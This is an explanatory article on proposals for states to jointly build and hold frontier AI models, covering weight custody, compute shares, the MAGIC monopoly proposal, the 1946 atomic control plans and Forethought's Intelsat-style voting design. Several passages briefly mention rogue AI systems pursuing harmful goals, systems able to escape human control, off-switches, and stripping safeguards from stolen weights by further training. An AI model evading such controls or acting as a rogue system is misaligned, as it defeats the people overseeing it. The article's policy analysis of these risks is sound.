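# Multinational consortium proposals to develop and hold frontier AI in common

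## What a jointly held frontier model would be

Under proposals for a multinational AI consortium, several states would build a highly capable AI model together and keep it in an institution they jointly own and govern, with or without companies as partners. The plans range from a single laboratory for the whole world to a model for Europe or for a group of "middle powers", meaning states other than the United States and China with enough money, talent or industry to contribute. On 2 December 2026, seven European states (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a laboratory that pools public computing capacity and private investment, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026).

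Building a model jointly differs from overseeing models jointly. Under joint oversight, an international agency inspects models that companies or states build for themselves, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants it neither owns nor runs. Inspectors need access to the site and the right to test the model, but not billions for chips. A joint laboratory gives its members a model to run, which an inspectorate does not, but it leaves everyone else's models uninspected. Plans that give a joint laboratory a worldwide monopoly need both, because someone has to check that nobody else is training a rival model.

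### The model and its weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research institute RAND, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. That standard rises as more advanced models are developed, so a consortium that reaches the frontier has to keep training successors to stay there.

The model is a very large mathematical function. Developers train it by running huge quantities of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, while an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. When training ends, the weights are stored in a file. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations or in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour.

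As RAND points out, whoever takes the weights file can directly exploit what the developer paid for in data, algorithms and compute. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train it. The loss is permanent, because the copy runs without any contact with the developer and cannot be shut off remotely. Its new holder can also duplicate it, so even if a court or treaty body orders its deletion, nobody can confirm that every copy is gone. A little further training can strip out the model's safeguards.

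Custody means physical and legal control over where the weights are stored, who can run them and who can copy them. A state may formally own a third of a model without having any custody of its weights.

Most people use frontier models through hosted access. They send a request over a network, and the host runs the model on its own machines and sends back the answer. The host keeps the weights, can read the requests, and can limit the service, alter the model or end the arrangement. A user with enough of the model's outputs can still train an imitation on them, a technique called distillation. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Every user then has a copy that the developer cannot take back, although the developer can decline to publish the weights of its next model.

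*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo in favour of a middle-power consortium, argues that neither foreign-hosted models nor open models satisfy a government that wants assured use of the best models. Foreign hosts do not guarantee access. Open models come with licence restrictions, such as the Llama licence's ban on most military uses, and they trail the best closed models. The memo is not quite consistent about the size of this gap, which it puts at more than six months in one passage and at only three months for certain capabilities in another. More importantly, it predicts that the gap will widen, because security agencies will press developers to stop publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough.

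### Why a state would pool its effort

The economic case for a jointly held model is that the cost of training does not depend on how many people use the model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. A country of five million people that wants its own frontier model faces the same training bill as a country of eighty million. If ten countries share one model, they pay that bill once between them, and each can then buy computing for daily use in proportion to its own demand.

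Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $480 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, growing 2.4-fold a year. The cluster of chips to run it on would cost about $20.6 billion. They warn that the method is shaky, and most of the other forecasts they cite are higher. But the argument for a consortium depends only on the cost rising fast, because a fast-rising fixed cost drives out small buyers first.

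The political case rests on a dilemma that Abecassis and colleagues call dependency or weakness. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems risks data theft, worse terms of trade and losing access. A state that holds back to avoid these risks may fall behind economically and militarily. Backing a "national champion", a domestic company with government support, does not solve the problem in their view, because each country duplicates the same infrastructure and still ends up behind the frontier. A government has much less reason to pay for a joint laboratory if it thinks that a foreign host is unlikely to use its power, or that a second-best model is good enough for most purposes.

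### Who has the computing power

The memo also supplies the figures that advocates of pooling quote most. In November 2025 it gave the United States about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The American and Chinese figures trace back to a database of chip clusters kept by the research group Epoch AI, as it stood in May 2025. They show where the clusters are, not who uses them, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many are available remotely through the cloud. The database is also incomplete. The memo's own chart, from October 2025, gives China the equivalent of 231,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the common yardstick), but Epoch's later median estimate for chips smuggled into China alone, through 2025, is 660,000.

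According to a newer count in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to track chips, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same 27 October release, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. China had 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker.

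Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. The American share is above 70% on all these measures, and the Chinese share ranges from 5% to 18%.

The newer evidence on Europe is less precise and no more favourable. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, judged that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than a single site in Indiana that serves Amazon and Anthropic. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario exercise, puts Europe at around 5% of the world total in 2031. The 2025 figure still looks like a reasonable working estimate.

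A small share of the world's chips does not by itself rule out training one good model, since a single run uses only a fraction of the total. But it matters who owns the chips. If a consortium rented from an American cloud company, its weights would sit on a non-member's machines, and possibly in a non-member's building. Abecassis and colleagues accept renting as a way to begin but warn that this vulnerability grows with time.

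### The price of guarding the file

Holding a frontier model is worthwhile only if the holder can prevent its theft, and the likely thieves include the intelligence services of major powers. RAND's highest level of protection, Security Level 5, is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable of these services. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from the leading laboratories, models such an attacker as 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. Defending against such an attacker requires special buildings, vetted staff and chips with security features that take years to develop. The draft concentrates on what developers must begin now to have the option of Security Level 5 protection by 2028 or 2029.

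In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a plan addressed to the US government, Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against such an attacker. Nevo estimated that full-scale facilities able to do both would cost tens of billions of dollars, and expected the effort to need the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies as well. The estimate covers whole data centres, so it doesn't show how much security adds to the cost. The total is comparable to the European Union's entire commitment to AI computing, which the memo puts at more than €20 billion. A middle-sized state would struggle to raise that much alone, and might find it even harder to provide the counterintelligence service needed.

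Guarding a finished model may be easier than guarding one in training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers can already use proven technology to build top-security sites for running trained models. Such sites have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. These constraints might suit a defence ministry but would not suit a public service with millions of users.

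### Five questions for any proposal

Every plan for a joint laboratory has to answer the same five questions, whether or not its authors take them one at a time.

1. Who may join? The rule may admit every state, only democracies, only EU members, or whoever brings money or chips. It also has to cover latecomers and expulsion.
2. Who decides? Members may have one vote each, or weighted voting may tie votes to money, use or ownership. Someone must have the authority to start a training run, release a model or stop one.
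3. Who pays? Contributions can be cash, but also chips, electricity, data or researchers.
4. Who holds the weights? One host may keep them, several members may keep copies, or a site under special legal status may.
5. Who gets access, and in what form? Members may use the model over a network, receive a licensed copy, or see the weights published. Non-members may get the same, or less, or nothing.

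Abecassis and colleagues leave much of this to the founding members. They suggest that licensing rights and access could grow with a member's contribution, following the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory. They assume licensing for illustration but don't recommend it over central hosting or open release. Leaving these questions open is understandable in a memo meant to bring governments into negotiations, but it postpones the hard part, because answering one question narrows the options for the others.

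### Five states and one data centre

Suppose five states, A to E, train one model for $10 billion. A pays $4 billion, B $3 billion, C $1.5 billion, D $1 billion and E $0.5 billion. The data centre is in A, which has the electricity and a secure site, and the only copy of the weights is stored there.

Once training is over, B will have spent $3 billion and will hold nothing, and A can cut it off at any time. B will therefore want a guarantee before it pays, such as a treaty right to 30% of the machine time, which A may not reclaim when it wants the chips for the next model. The guarantee needs a remedy if A breaks it, and the obvious remedy is a second copy of the weights in B.

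But then C, D and E will ask for copies too. Five copies mean five sites to build and guard, and a theft from any of them would end all five states' exclusive hold on the model. If each site had an independent 2% risk of theft in a year, the yearly risk for the group would rise from 2% to nearly 10%. The copies also weaken the membership rules, because E would lose its vote if expelled but still have the model.

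Voting rules also interact with custody. If each state has one vote and a simple majority decides, C, D and E can outvote A and B although they paid less than a third of the cost, and A may hesitate to build on those terms. If votes are proportional to money contributed and decisions need two-thirds, A can block any decision alone. Because A also controls the building, the other four would have to trust it with both the veto and the building.

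Publishing the weights would make B's guarantee unnecessary and save the cost of guarding the file. It would also give a sixth state, which paid nothing, the same model as B, so B would have little reason to contribute to the next one. Selling the sixth state hosted access would bring in revenue but use machine time that the members paid for. Some combinations of these terms could work, but the states would have to negotiate them together. An agreement that fixed contributions first and left custody for later would leave B with very little to bargain with.

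### Four families of view

The published positions fall into four broad groups, which differ first on whether there should be a laboratory and, if so, who should be in it.

- One worldwide laboratory should have a monopoly on the most advanced models, as in the 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work).
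- A coalition of democracies that includes the United States should build the model, as in a design from the research organisation Forethought.
- Europe or the middle powers should build one without the United States, on the pattern of CERN or of the aircraft maker Airbus.
- States should not build a joint laboratory at all, and should put their money and diplomacy into other ways of gaining access or limiting risk.

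## One exclusive laboratory for the whole world

Under the most sweeping proposal, only one institution in the world could legally build the most advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a short paper by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes this to reduce existential risk, the danger that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently takes control of the future away from humans.

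Hausenloy and colleagues argue for a monopoly partly because they think it is too late for outsiders to test a model after a company has built it, as many governance plans propose. A system may gain dangerous abilities quickly during training, so somebody has to be in a position to abort the run. They also think safer designs are likely to be slower to develop and less useful at first, a disadvantage they call a "safety tax", so a careful developer loses customers to a careless one. A laboratory without rivals could accept that disadvantage. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same month, gives the same reason for combining the laboratory with a worldwide limit on compute.

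### How the monopoly would work

A moratorium would bar everyone outside the laboratory from training runs above a set amount of compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ operations. Member states would order cloud companies, which rent computing power to most AI developers, to refuse larger runs. Hausenloy and colleagues say this would need no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. Governments would check one another's enforcement. Over time, they would also keep a register of advanced chips and deny chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

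Training runs below the limit would remain legal, although the authors suggest a second, lower threshold above which national regulators would audit a run. They expect narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, to be unaffected. But the limit is based on the number of operations, whatever the system's purpose, so a narrow system that needed a run above the limit would presumably require an exemption.

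The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Researchers would look for designs that they can understand and whose abilities have known limits. They would move to more capable systems only after proving the current ones safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The authors admit that they have little empirical evidence that such designs exist.

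Any state could join. The United States and China might lead a first group, with an early, credible promise that others could join later. Hausenloy and colleagues want broad participation in the moratorium but would restrict the most sensitive research, so membership alone would not give a state access to the laboratory. The laboratory would choose scientists based on expertise, security and conflicts of interest, balancing nationalities as far as possible. It would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

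The laboratory would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, cut off from the internet, and among the most secure sites on Earth. Staff would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for leaks. They could not work on similar projects after leaving.

Members would receive the benefits in two stages. The first would be scientific results, for instance in medicine, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. If the laboratory later built general systems that it could control, member states would deploy them and share the profits "equitably", though the proposal includes no formula for dividing them.

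The MAGIC proposal also gives no voting rule or funding formula. *Taking control* promises democratic oversight, with research going ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" have judged it safe, but it does not specify which leaders, or what happens when they disagree. Of the five questions that any joint laboratory has to answer, the proposal answers those on membership and custody fairly clearly and the one on access partly, but says almost nothing about who decides and who pays.

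Hausenloy and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not discuss whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. They cite as precedents the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer; an agreement on medical patents; and the wartime secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The last is an awkward choice, since Soviet spies were working inside the project. None of the three put a strategic technology under international ownership. The United States proposed doing so in 1946, in a plan the MAGIC paper does not mention.

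### The atomic plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson how an international body might control atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. The consultants wrote in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, that they had first tried to make inspection work and had unanimously given up on it.

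The difficulty was that making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs involve much the same steps. If states were allowed to make fuel but not bomb material, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was for. One uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people as well as read instruments. Few good scientists would want a career looking for evidence of bad faith, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fail to recognise a new kind of plant. Every state would also suspect its neighbours of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

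So the consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and conduct all research on atomic explosives. States and companies could do the rest under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, building small research reactors, and generating power with fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants estimated that this would open about half of all atomic power to competition.

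Under this division, nobody would have to establish anyone's intentions. A uranium mine run by anyone but the Authority would be a violation, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. Barnard and colleagues argued that an operation that should not exist is much easier to spot than misuse inside a lawful one. The task was also simpler because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and so the only one the Authority absolutely had to control.

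The consultants wrongly believed that the Authority could "denature" its fuel, making it very hard to use in bombs without a large industrial effort. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about AI, points out that this is not technically possible. The line between safe and dangerous activities was therefore less secure than they thought, although they did expect it to move and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it.

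An international guard could not hold a plant against the host country's army, so the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. If one government seized those on its soil, the others would have comparable ones on theirs.

### The order of steps and the veto

The consultants left the timetable to negotiation. The United States would hand over information first and plants later, and could keep making bombs for a period set by its government. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman would not give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

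Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch made it stricter. In the speech of 14 June 1946 published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also demanded that no great power be able to use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect an offender. He argued that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the whole control system was working.

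Zaidi and Dafoe see a second, hidden veto in this timetable. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets while the United States could still walk away without having given up much.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union kept its veto, would then handle scientific exchange and compliance. Zaidi and Dafoe write that penalties would be left to each country's own law, but a July news report, N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, quotes Gromyko as insisting that the Security Council could impose sanctions too. He also called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated.

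The two sides also had to settle who would decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin. The report that the commission eventually adopted gave that decision to the commission, according to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. To Moscow this looked like a bad deal, because its opponents would have decided when the Americans had to disarm. Poland was the Soviet Union's only supporter on the twelve-member commission in the final vote.

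Ten members voted for the Baruch Plan on 31 December 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the plan went no further because it still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

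Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and think the veto clause was probably worthless. The only serious sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would have been war, and a voting rule could neither start nor prevent one. By the middle of 1946, both Washington and Moscow were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In August 1945, Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

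Soviet archives show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, so the Soviet position did move on paper. But forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Some campaigners for a world AI laboratory still look to this plan. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* calls it the most appropriate inspiration and presents it as a near success. But both governments whose consent mattered were working on bombs throughout the talks, so the plan was further from success than the vote of ten to none suggests.

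### Who would stop first this time

MAGIC raises the same dispute over whether restraint or verification should come first. Hausenloy and colleagues sketch a path that begins with national moratoriums in the United States and a few other countries that host most advanced development, which would lead to a treaty and then to the laboratory. The leading country would restrain itself before any international verification existed, which is close to what Gromyko asked for and Truman refused.

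International control might be easier to agree on for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. A government that halts large training runs keeps its chips, its engineers and every model it already has, so it could resume quite quickly if others cheated, whereas a government that destroys its bombs and dismantles its plants needs years to rebuild them. Zaidi and Dafoe add that today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did, and that their interests are less directly opposed.

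Most of the other differences they list make an agreement harder. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled atomic energy, and AI is already a large business. There has been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Also, once a nuclear power can survive an attack and strike back, more bombs add little, but there is no obvious point at which a better AI system stops being worth having. A state may therefore gain more by cheating on MAGIC than a state with a secure nuclear arsenal would by building more bombs.

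*A Narrow Path* (2024) makes the ban the first goal. Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC paper, presented this roadmap on the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. It would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, for about twenty years. It would also forbid AI that substantially improves other AI, and systems that can reliably escape human control. The international laboratory belongs to a later phase, alongside a permanent system of oversight. Governments could therefore start the ban without first agreeing on a joint institution. However, they would have to give up the technology long before the laboratory had anything to offer in return, whereas the MAGIC paper presents a share in the benefits as a main reason to sign.

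### Finding and stopping outsiders

Even if every major power signed, a monopoly would end the race only if members could find and stop anyone who trained a large model in secret. Hausenloy and colleagues argue for monitoring compute, because chips are physical objects and every kind of AI needs them. They cite researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips for a leading model.

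Five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, which makes Washington's participation indispensable and most of the known chips easy to locate. But three of the five, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, both rent out computing power and train their own models. A rule that cloud companies must report their customers' large jobs is little use when the company is its own customer. Governments that run their own data centres pose the same problem. To monitor these owners, the consortium's members would need outside inspectors or meters in the chips, and could not rely on the existing records that the proposal envisages.

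A deeper weakness is that MAGIC's inspectors would have a harder job than those of the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. The Authority would have treated any uranium mine outside its control as a warning sign. MAGIC would leave thousands of large data centres in private and national hands, where they could lawfully run models and train smaller ones. Inspectors would have to find out whether a legal data centre was being used illegally, a task that Barnard and colleagues thought inspectors could not manage.

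Progress in training methods would make a fixed compute limit less effective. If efficiency tripled every year, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that would originally have taken 27 times as many. Hausenloy and colleagues anticipate this and propose that members lower the limit over time. In this example, members would have to cut it to one twenty-seventh of its original level just to keep capabilities from rising. Each cut would bring more companies, universities and smaller data centres under the ban, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a compute limit might eventually become unworkable.

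The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal that builds on MAGIC, would have an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources hold most of the world's frontier compute in a small number of secure facilities and coordinate development there. This is closer than MAGIC to the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy, because any large cluster elsewhere would be suspicious, whatever its use. Controlling the compute would also let the organisation supervise how people use finished models, which a limit on training does not cover.

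The strategy also differs from MAGIC in that each member state would keep its own means of monitoring the organisation and halting dangerous work. These would range from shared off-switches to, in extreme cases, acting alone against a facility. This is meant to stop the organisation from becoming a tyranny, but members could also misuse their power to intervene. A member that was falling behind might call a rival's project dangerous simply because it was succeeding.

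Setting up the laboratory would be harder still, because the United States would have to let an international body take charge of chips that belong mostly to American companies. The strategy relies on pressure from an early coalition of France, Britain or other willing states, which would announce in advance what kinds of AI development might lead them to intervene. This might persuade Washington and Beijing to negotiate, but it could just as easily convince them to guard their data centres and continue development.

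### Power in one place

If the monopoly held, one organisation would control the only systems of their kind. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that the present arrangement is worse, because a few companies make the decisions in private and the countries that suffer the consequences have no say. Under MAGIC, those countries would at least be members. This is a fair criticism of the companies, but it doesn't show that members would control the laboratory. Without a voting rule, a small state knows only that it would share some of the benefits and have to obey the ban.

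The 1946 plan would have dispersed plants among countries as a physical safeguard. MAGIC lacks this safeguard because its basic design puts everything at one site. Dispersing MAGIC in the same way would be awkward, because extra copies of the weights would add to the risk of theft.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, accepts that drawback in order to disperse power. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he proposed a network of non-profit laboratories spread across several democracies. Governments would provide most of the money, but the laboratories would be independent of them. Their only mission would be to build safe AI that could defend humanity against "rogue" systems, which pursue harmful goals whether or not a human intended them to. Their rules would forbid using the technology for military or economic dominance.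 An umbrella organisation, linked to a global body such as the United Nations, would coordinate the laboratories, set common safety standards and perhaps pool computing power.

Bengio wants several laboratories mainly to avoid a single point of failure. If one laboratory lost control of its AI, the rogue system would face several others at least as capable. If a host country ceased to be a democracy, the others would hold comparable technology. He also expects separate teams to progress faster by trying different approaches and sharing their findings with each other, though not publicly.

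The argument about rogue systems assumes that capable defenders can contain a capable attacker. That may not hold for an attack such as an engineered virus, which only has to succeed once. Laboratories that share their methods may also share their mistakes, so several systems could fail in the same way. The political argument is stronger because a coup or a bad election is unlikely to happen in every country at once, and the safeguard does not depend on anyone solving a technical problem.

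Bengio's network would not end the race, however. He supports regulation but expects it to be imperfect, so he wants the laboratories as a second line of defence. They would then have to stay ahead of what others were building, including in countries outside the group. This would be the pressure that MAGIC proposes to remove.

They concede that a single centre might slow down safety research, and suggest that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, though this would make it somewhat less secure. The network would have the variety of approaches Bengio wants. But it would disperse power only if the laboratories could refuse orders from the centre, and they might then refuse an order to stop training.

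## A coalition of democracies that includes the United States

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, starts with terms that the United States might accept, because no plan can stop frontier training worldwide without its consent. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes that the United States hold a majority of the votes and that its allies be able to block a short list of decisions. He calls the proposed project "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that built the first worldwide satellite telephone network. He expects many of the details to be wrong, but includes them so that others can criticise something specific.

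### The terms

MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, and proposes that nine countries found a project to build it. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is even more important to that supply, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. China, Taiwan and the European Union could join later by buying equity and accepting the rules. Companies could do the same, but their shares would carry no votes.

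The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Later members could buy another 23% in stages, which would help pay for successive training runs. The last 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", half divided equally and half by population. Votes and profits would follow equity, and any country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors.

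The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the model, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in exchange for a lead long enough for the project to slow down or pause at dangerous moments. He expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, far above the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028.

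Members would need the organisation's permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ operations, a limit a thousand times higher than the one in the MAGIC proposal. They would also have to let inspectors check that any such model was not learning to automate AI research. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states, and the leaders of all nine founding states would have access to off-switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them.

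A non-member would be in good standing if it stayed below the training limit and did not attack members. It would get cheap but restricted hosted access, its share of the reserved equity, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. Only members could buy frontier chips, so even a non-member in good standing would depend on the project for its most advanced AI.

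The treaty would be provisional. Members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill takes the idea of a provisional treaty, like the weighted voting, from Intelsat.

### How the satellite consortium worked

In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a worldwide satellite system with other countries. Joseph Pelton, who worked for COMSAT and later for Intelsat, recalls in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (2025) that the US government first considered signing a separate agreement with each country. European governments formed a bloc and insisted on an international organisation.

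Intelsat's founding terms of August 1964 appear in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member paid a fixed percentage of the estimated $200 million cost and held the same percentage of the satellites and the votes. COMSAT held 61% for the United States, Britain had 8.4%, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, gives the American share as 60.1%, apparently by mistake. It explains that the percentages reflected estimated telephone traffic, and that counting long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, benefited the Americans.

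The United States could decide routine matters alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, required its votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so at least one European member had to agree. But if the committee could not settle some of these matters within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, and those three countries could help the United States outvote the European members. Britain's 8.4 points were not enough to meet even the lower requirement. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17% in total, which kept the American share above half.

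In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously, though members were not always happy with them. Pelton describes an early argument over a satellite that NASA wanted for its crewed space flights and offered to pay for. The Swiss representative objected that building it would delay a much larger satellite that more European countries could use, but the committee built NASA's satellite first.

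Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in 1969, and its charge for a telephone circuit fell from $64,000 a year to $10,000 by the early 1980s. Callers did not get the full benefit, because the national telephone monopolies that owned Intelsat had little reason to cut their own prices. A government that resold access to a jointly owned AI model might behave the same way.

The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973 and greatly reduced American control. Its text, in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), capped each board member at 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States could therefore no longer pass a decision alone, and it could block one only if at least three other governors also withheld their support. An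 assembly in which each state had one vote considered general policy. COMSAT gave up managing the system by 1979.

The US government later turned against the arrangement. By the mid-1980s it was encouraging private competitors, according to *Telecommunications* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Intelsat's own managers came to believe that decisions among governments were too slow for a competitive market. Congress called for full privatisation in 2000. In July 2001 Intelsat, by then with 148 member countries, transferred its satellites to a private company. SES, a Luxembourg competitor, bought that company in July 2025.

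### What carries over to AI

MacAskill and Hadshar draw two lessons that seem sound. A dominant state may accept a joint system if weighted votes protect its position, and a small group can act quickly if it puts off the hardest questions. Intelsat's founders signed their agreement two years after the American law, partly because they had promised to renegotiate it. Europe correctly expected to be in a stronger position by then.

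The promise to reopen talks may be worth less in AI. If the first AGI helped its owner build better ones, the leading country's advantage could grow, and the allies might have a weaker position when talks resumed. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the United States might be less willing to trade away later influence if it expected its lead to grow.

The satellite system also needed foreign partners, whereas a country with a powerful AI model can use it at home without another country's agreement. International telephone calls required ground stations abroad, so foreign governments had to build them or let Americans build them. They also had to agree to reserve radio frequencies.

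Intelsat could also leave out the most sensitive technology. The treaty let members use inventions from jointly funded work without paying royalties, but it excluded launch rockets, whose technology was also useful for missiles. Armed forces had separate satellites. Sensitive uses of an AI model are harder to separate, because the same weights might help to design a medicine or plan a cyberattack. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting full technical access to a few trusted founders, which would reduce the risk but make later members more like customers.

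In some ways the allies are in a stronger position with AI than they were with satellites. The United States could build satellites without them, but it relies on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print advanced chips, and on TSMC in Taiwan to make the chips. MacAskill and Hadshar add that the gains from AGI could be so large that a small share would satisfy most countries. But gains that large might also make the leading country more determined to keep control.

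### Who can pass a decision, and who can block one

Under Forethought's design, an ordinary decision needs more than half the votes. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include choosing the company that builds the model, setting limits on the values it is trained to follow, deploying it, releasing its weights and removing a country from good standing.

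MacAskill does not say how the 15% is divided among the eight smaller founders, or say clearly whether the reserved 10% carries votes. Suppose the eight have equal shares of just under 1.9% each, countries buy all of the 23% on sale, and the reserved shares carry votes.

| Who votes in favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---:|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
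| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| The United States, five other founders and later members with 6% | 67.4% | Passes | Passes |
| The United States and every country except the other founders | 85% | Passes | Fails, with one founder of nine |
| Every country except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |

The United States can block any decision. Any four of the other founders can block a major decision, although they have only 7.5% of the votes. The later members and the holders of reserved shares cannot block one even if they all vote together, because their 33% falls just short of the required third.

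The vote of a small founder such as the Netherlands never affects ordinary decisions, because the United States always determines the result. It matters much more on major decisions, which need the agreement of five of the eight smaller founders even if the United States and all the later members are in favour. In that case, the Dutch vote decides the result whenever exactly four of the other seven smaller founders are in favour, which happens in 35 of the 128 ways those seven could vote, or 27%.

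That influence comes entirely from the condition that counts founders, which the draft treaty in the same paper omits. The treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States and the later members would together hold 75%, so they could outvote the Netherlands and every other founder.

Non-voting shares could also let the United States meet the voting requirement for a major decision alone. If companies bought the whole 23% and the organisation counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds. The count of founders would then be the only check on it.

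The list of major decisions matters as much as the voting arithmetic. Intelsat's list included budgets, but MacAskill's omits both budgets and the decision to start a training run. Adopting a general policy on how to scale up safely would require two-thirds of the votes, but within that policy the United States could presumably begin a run that all its partners opposed.

### The alternatives and the author's doubts

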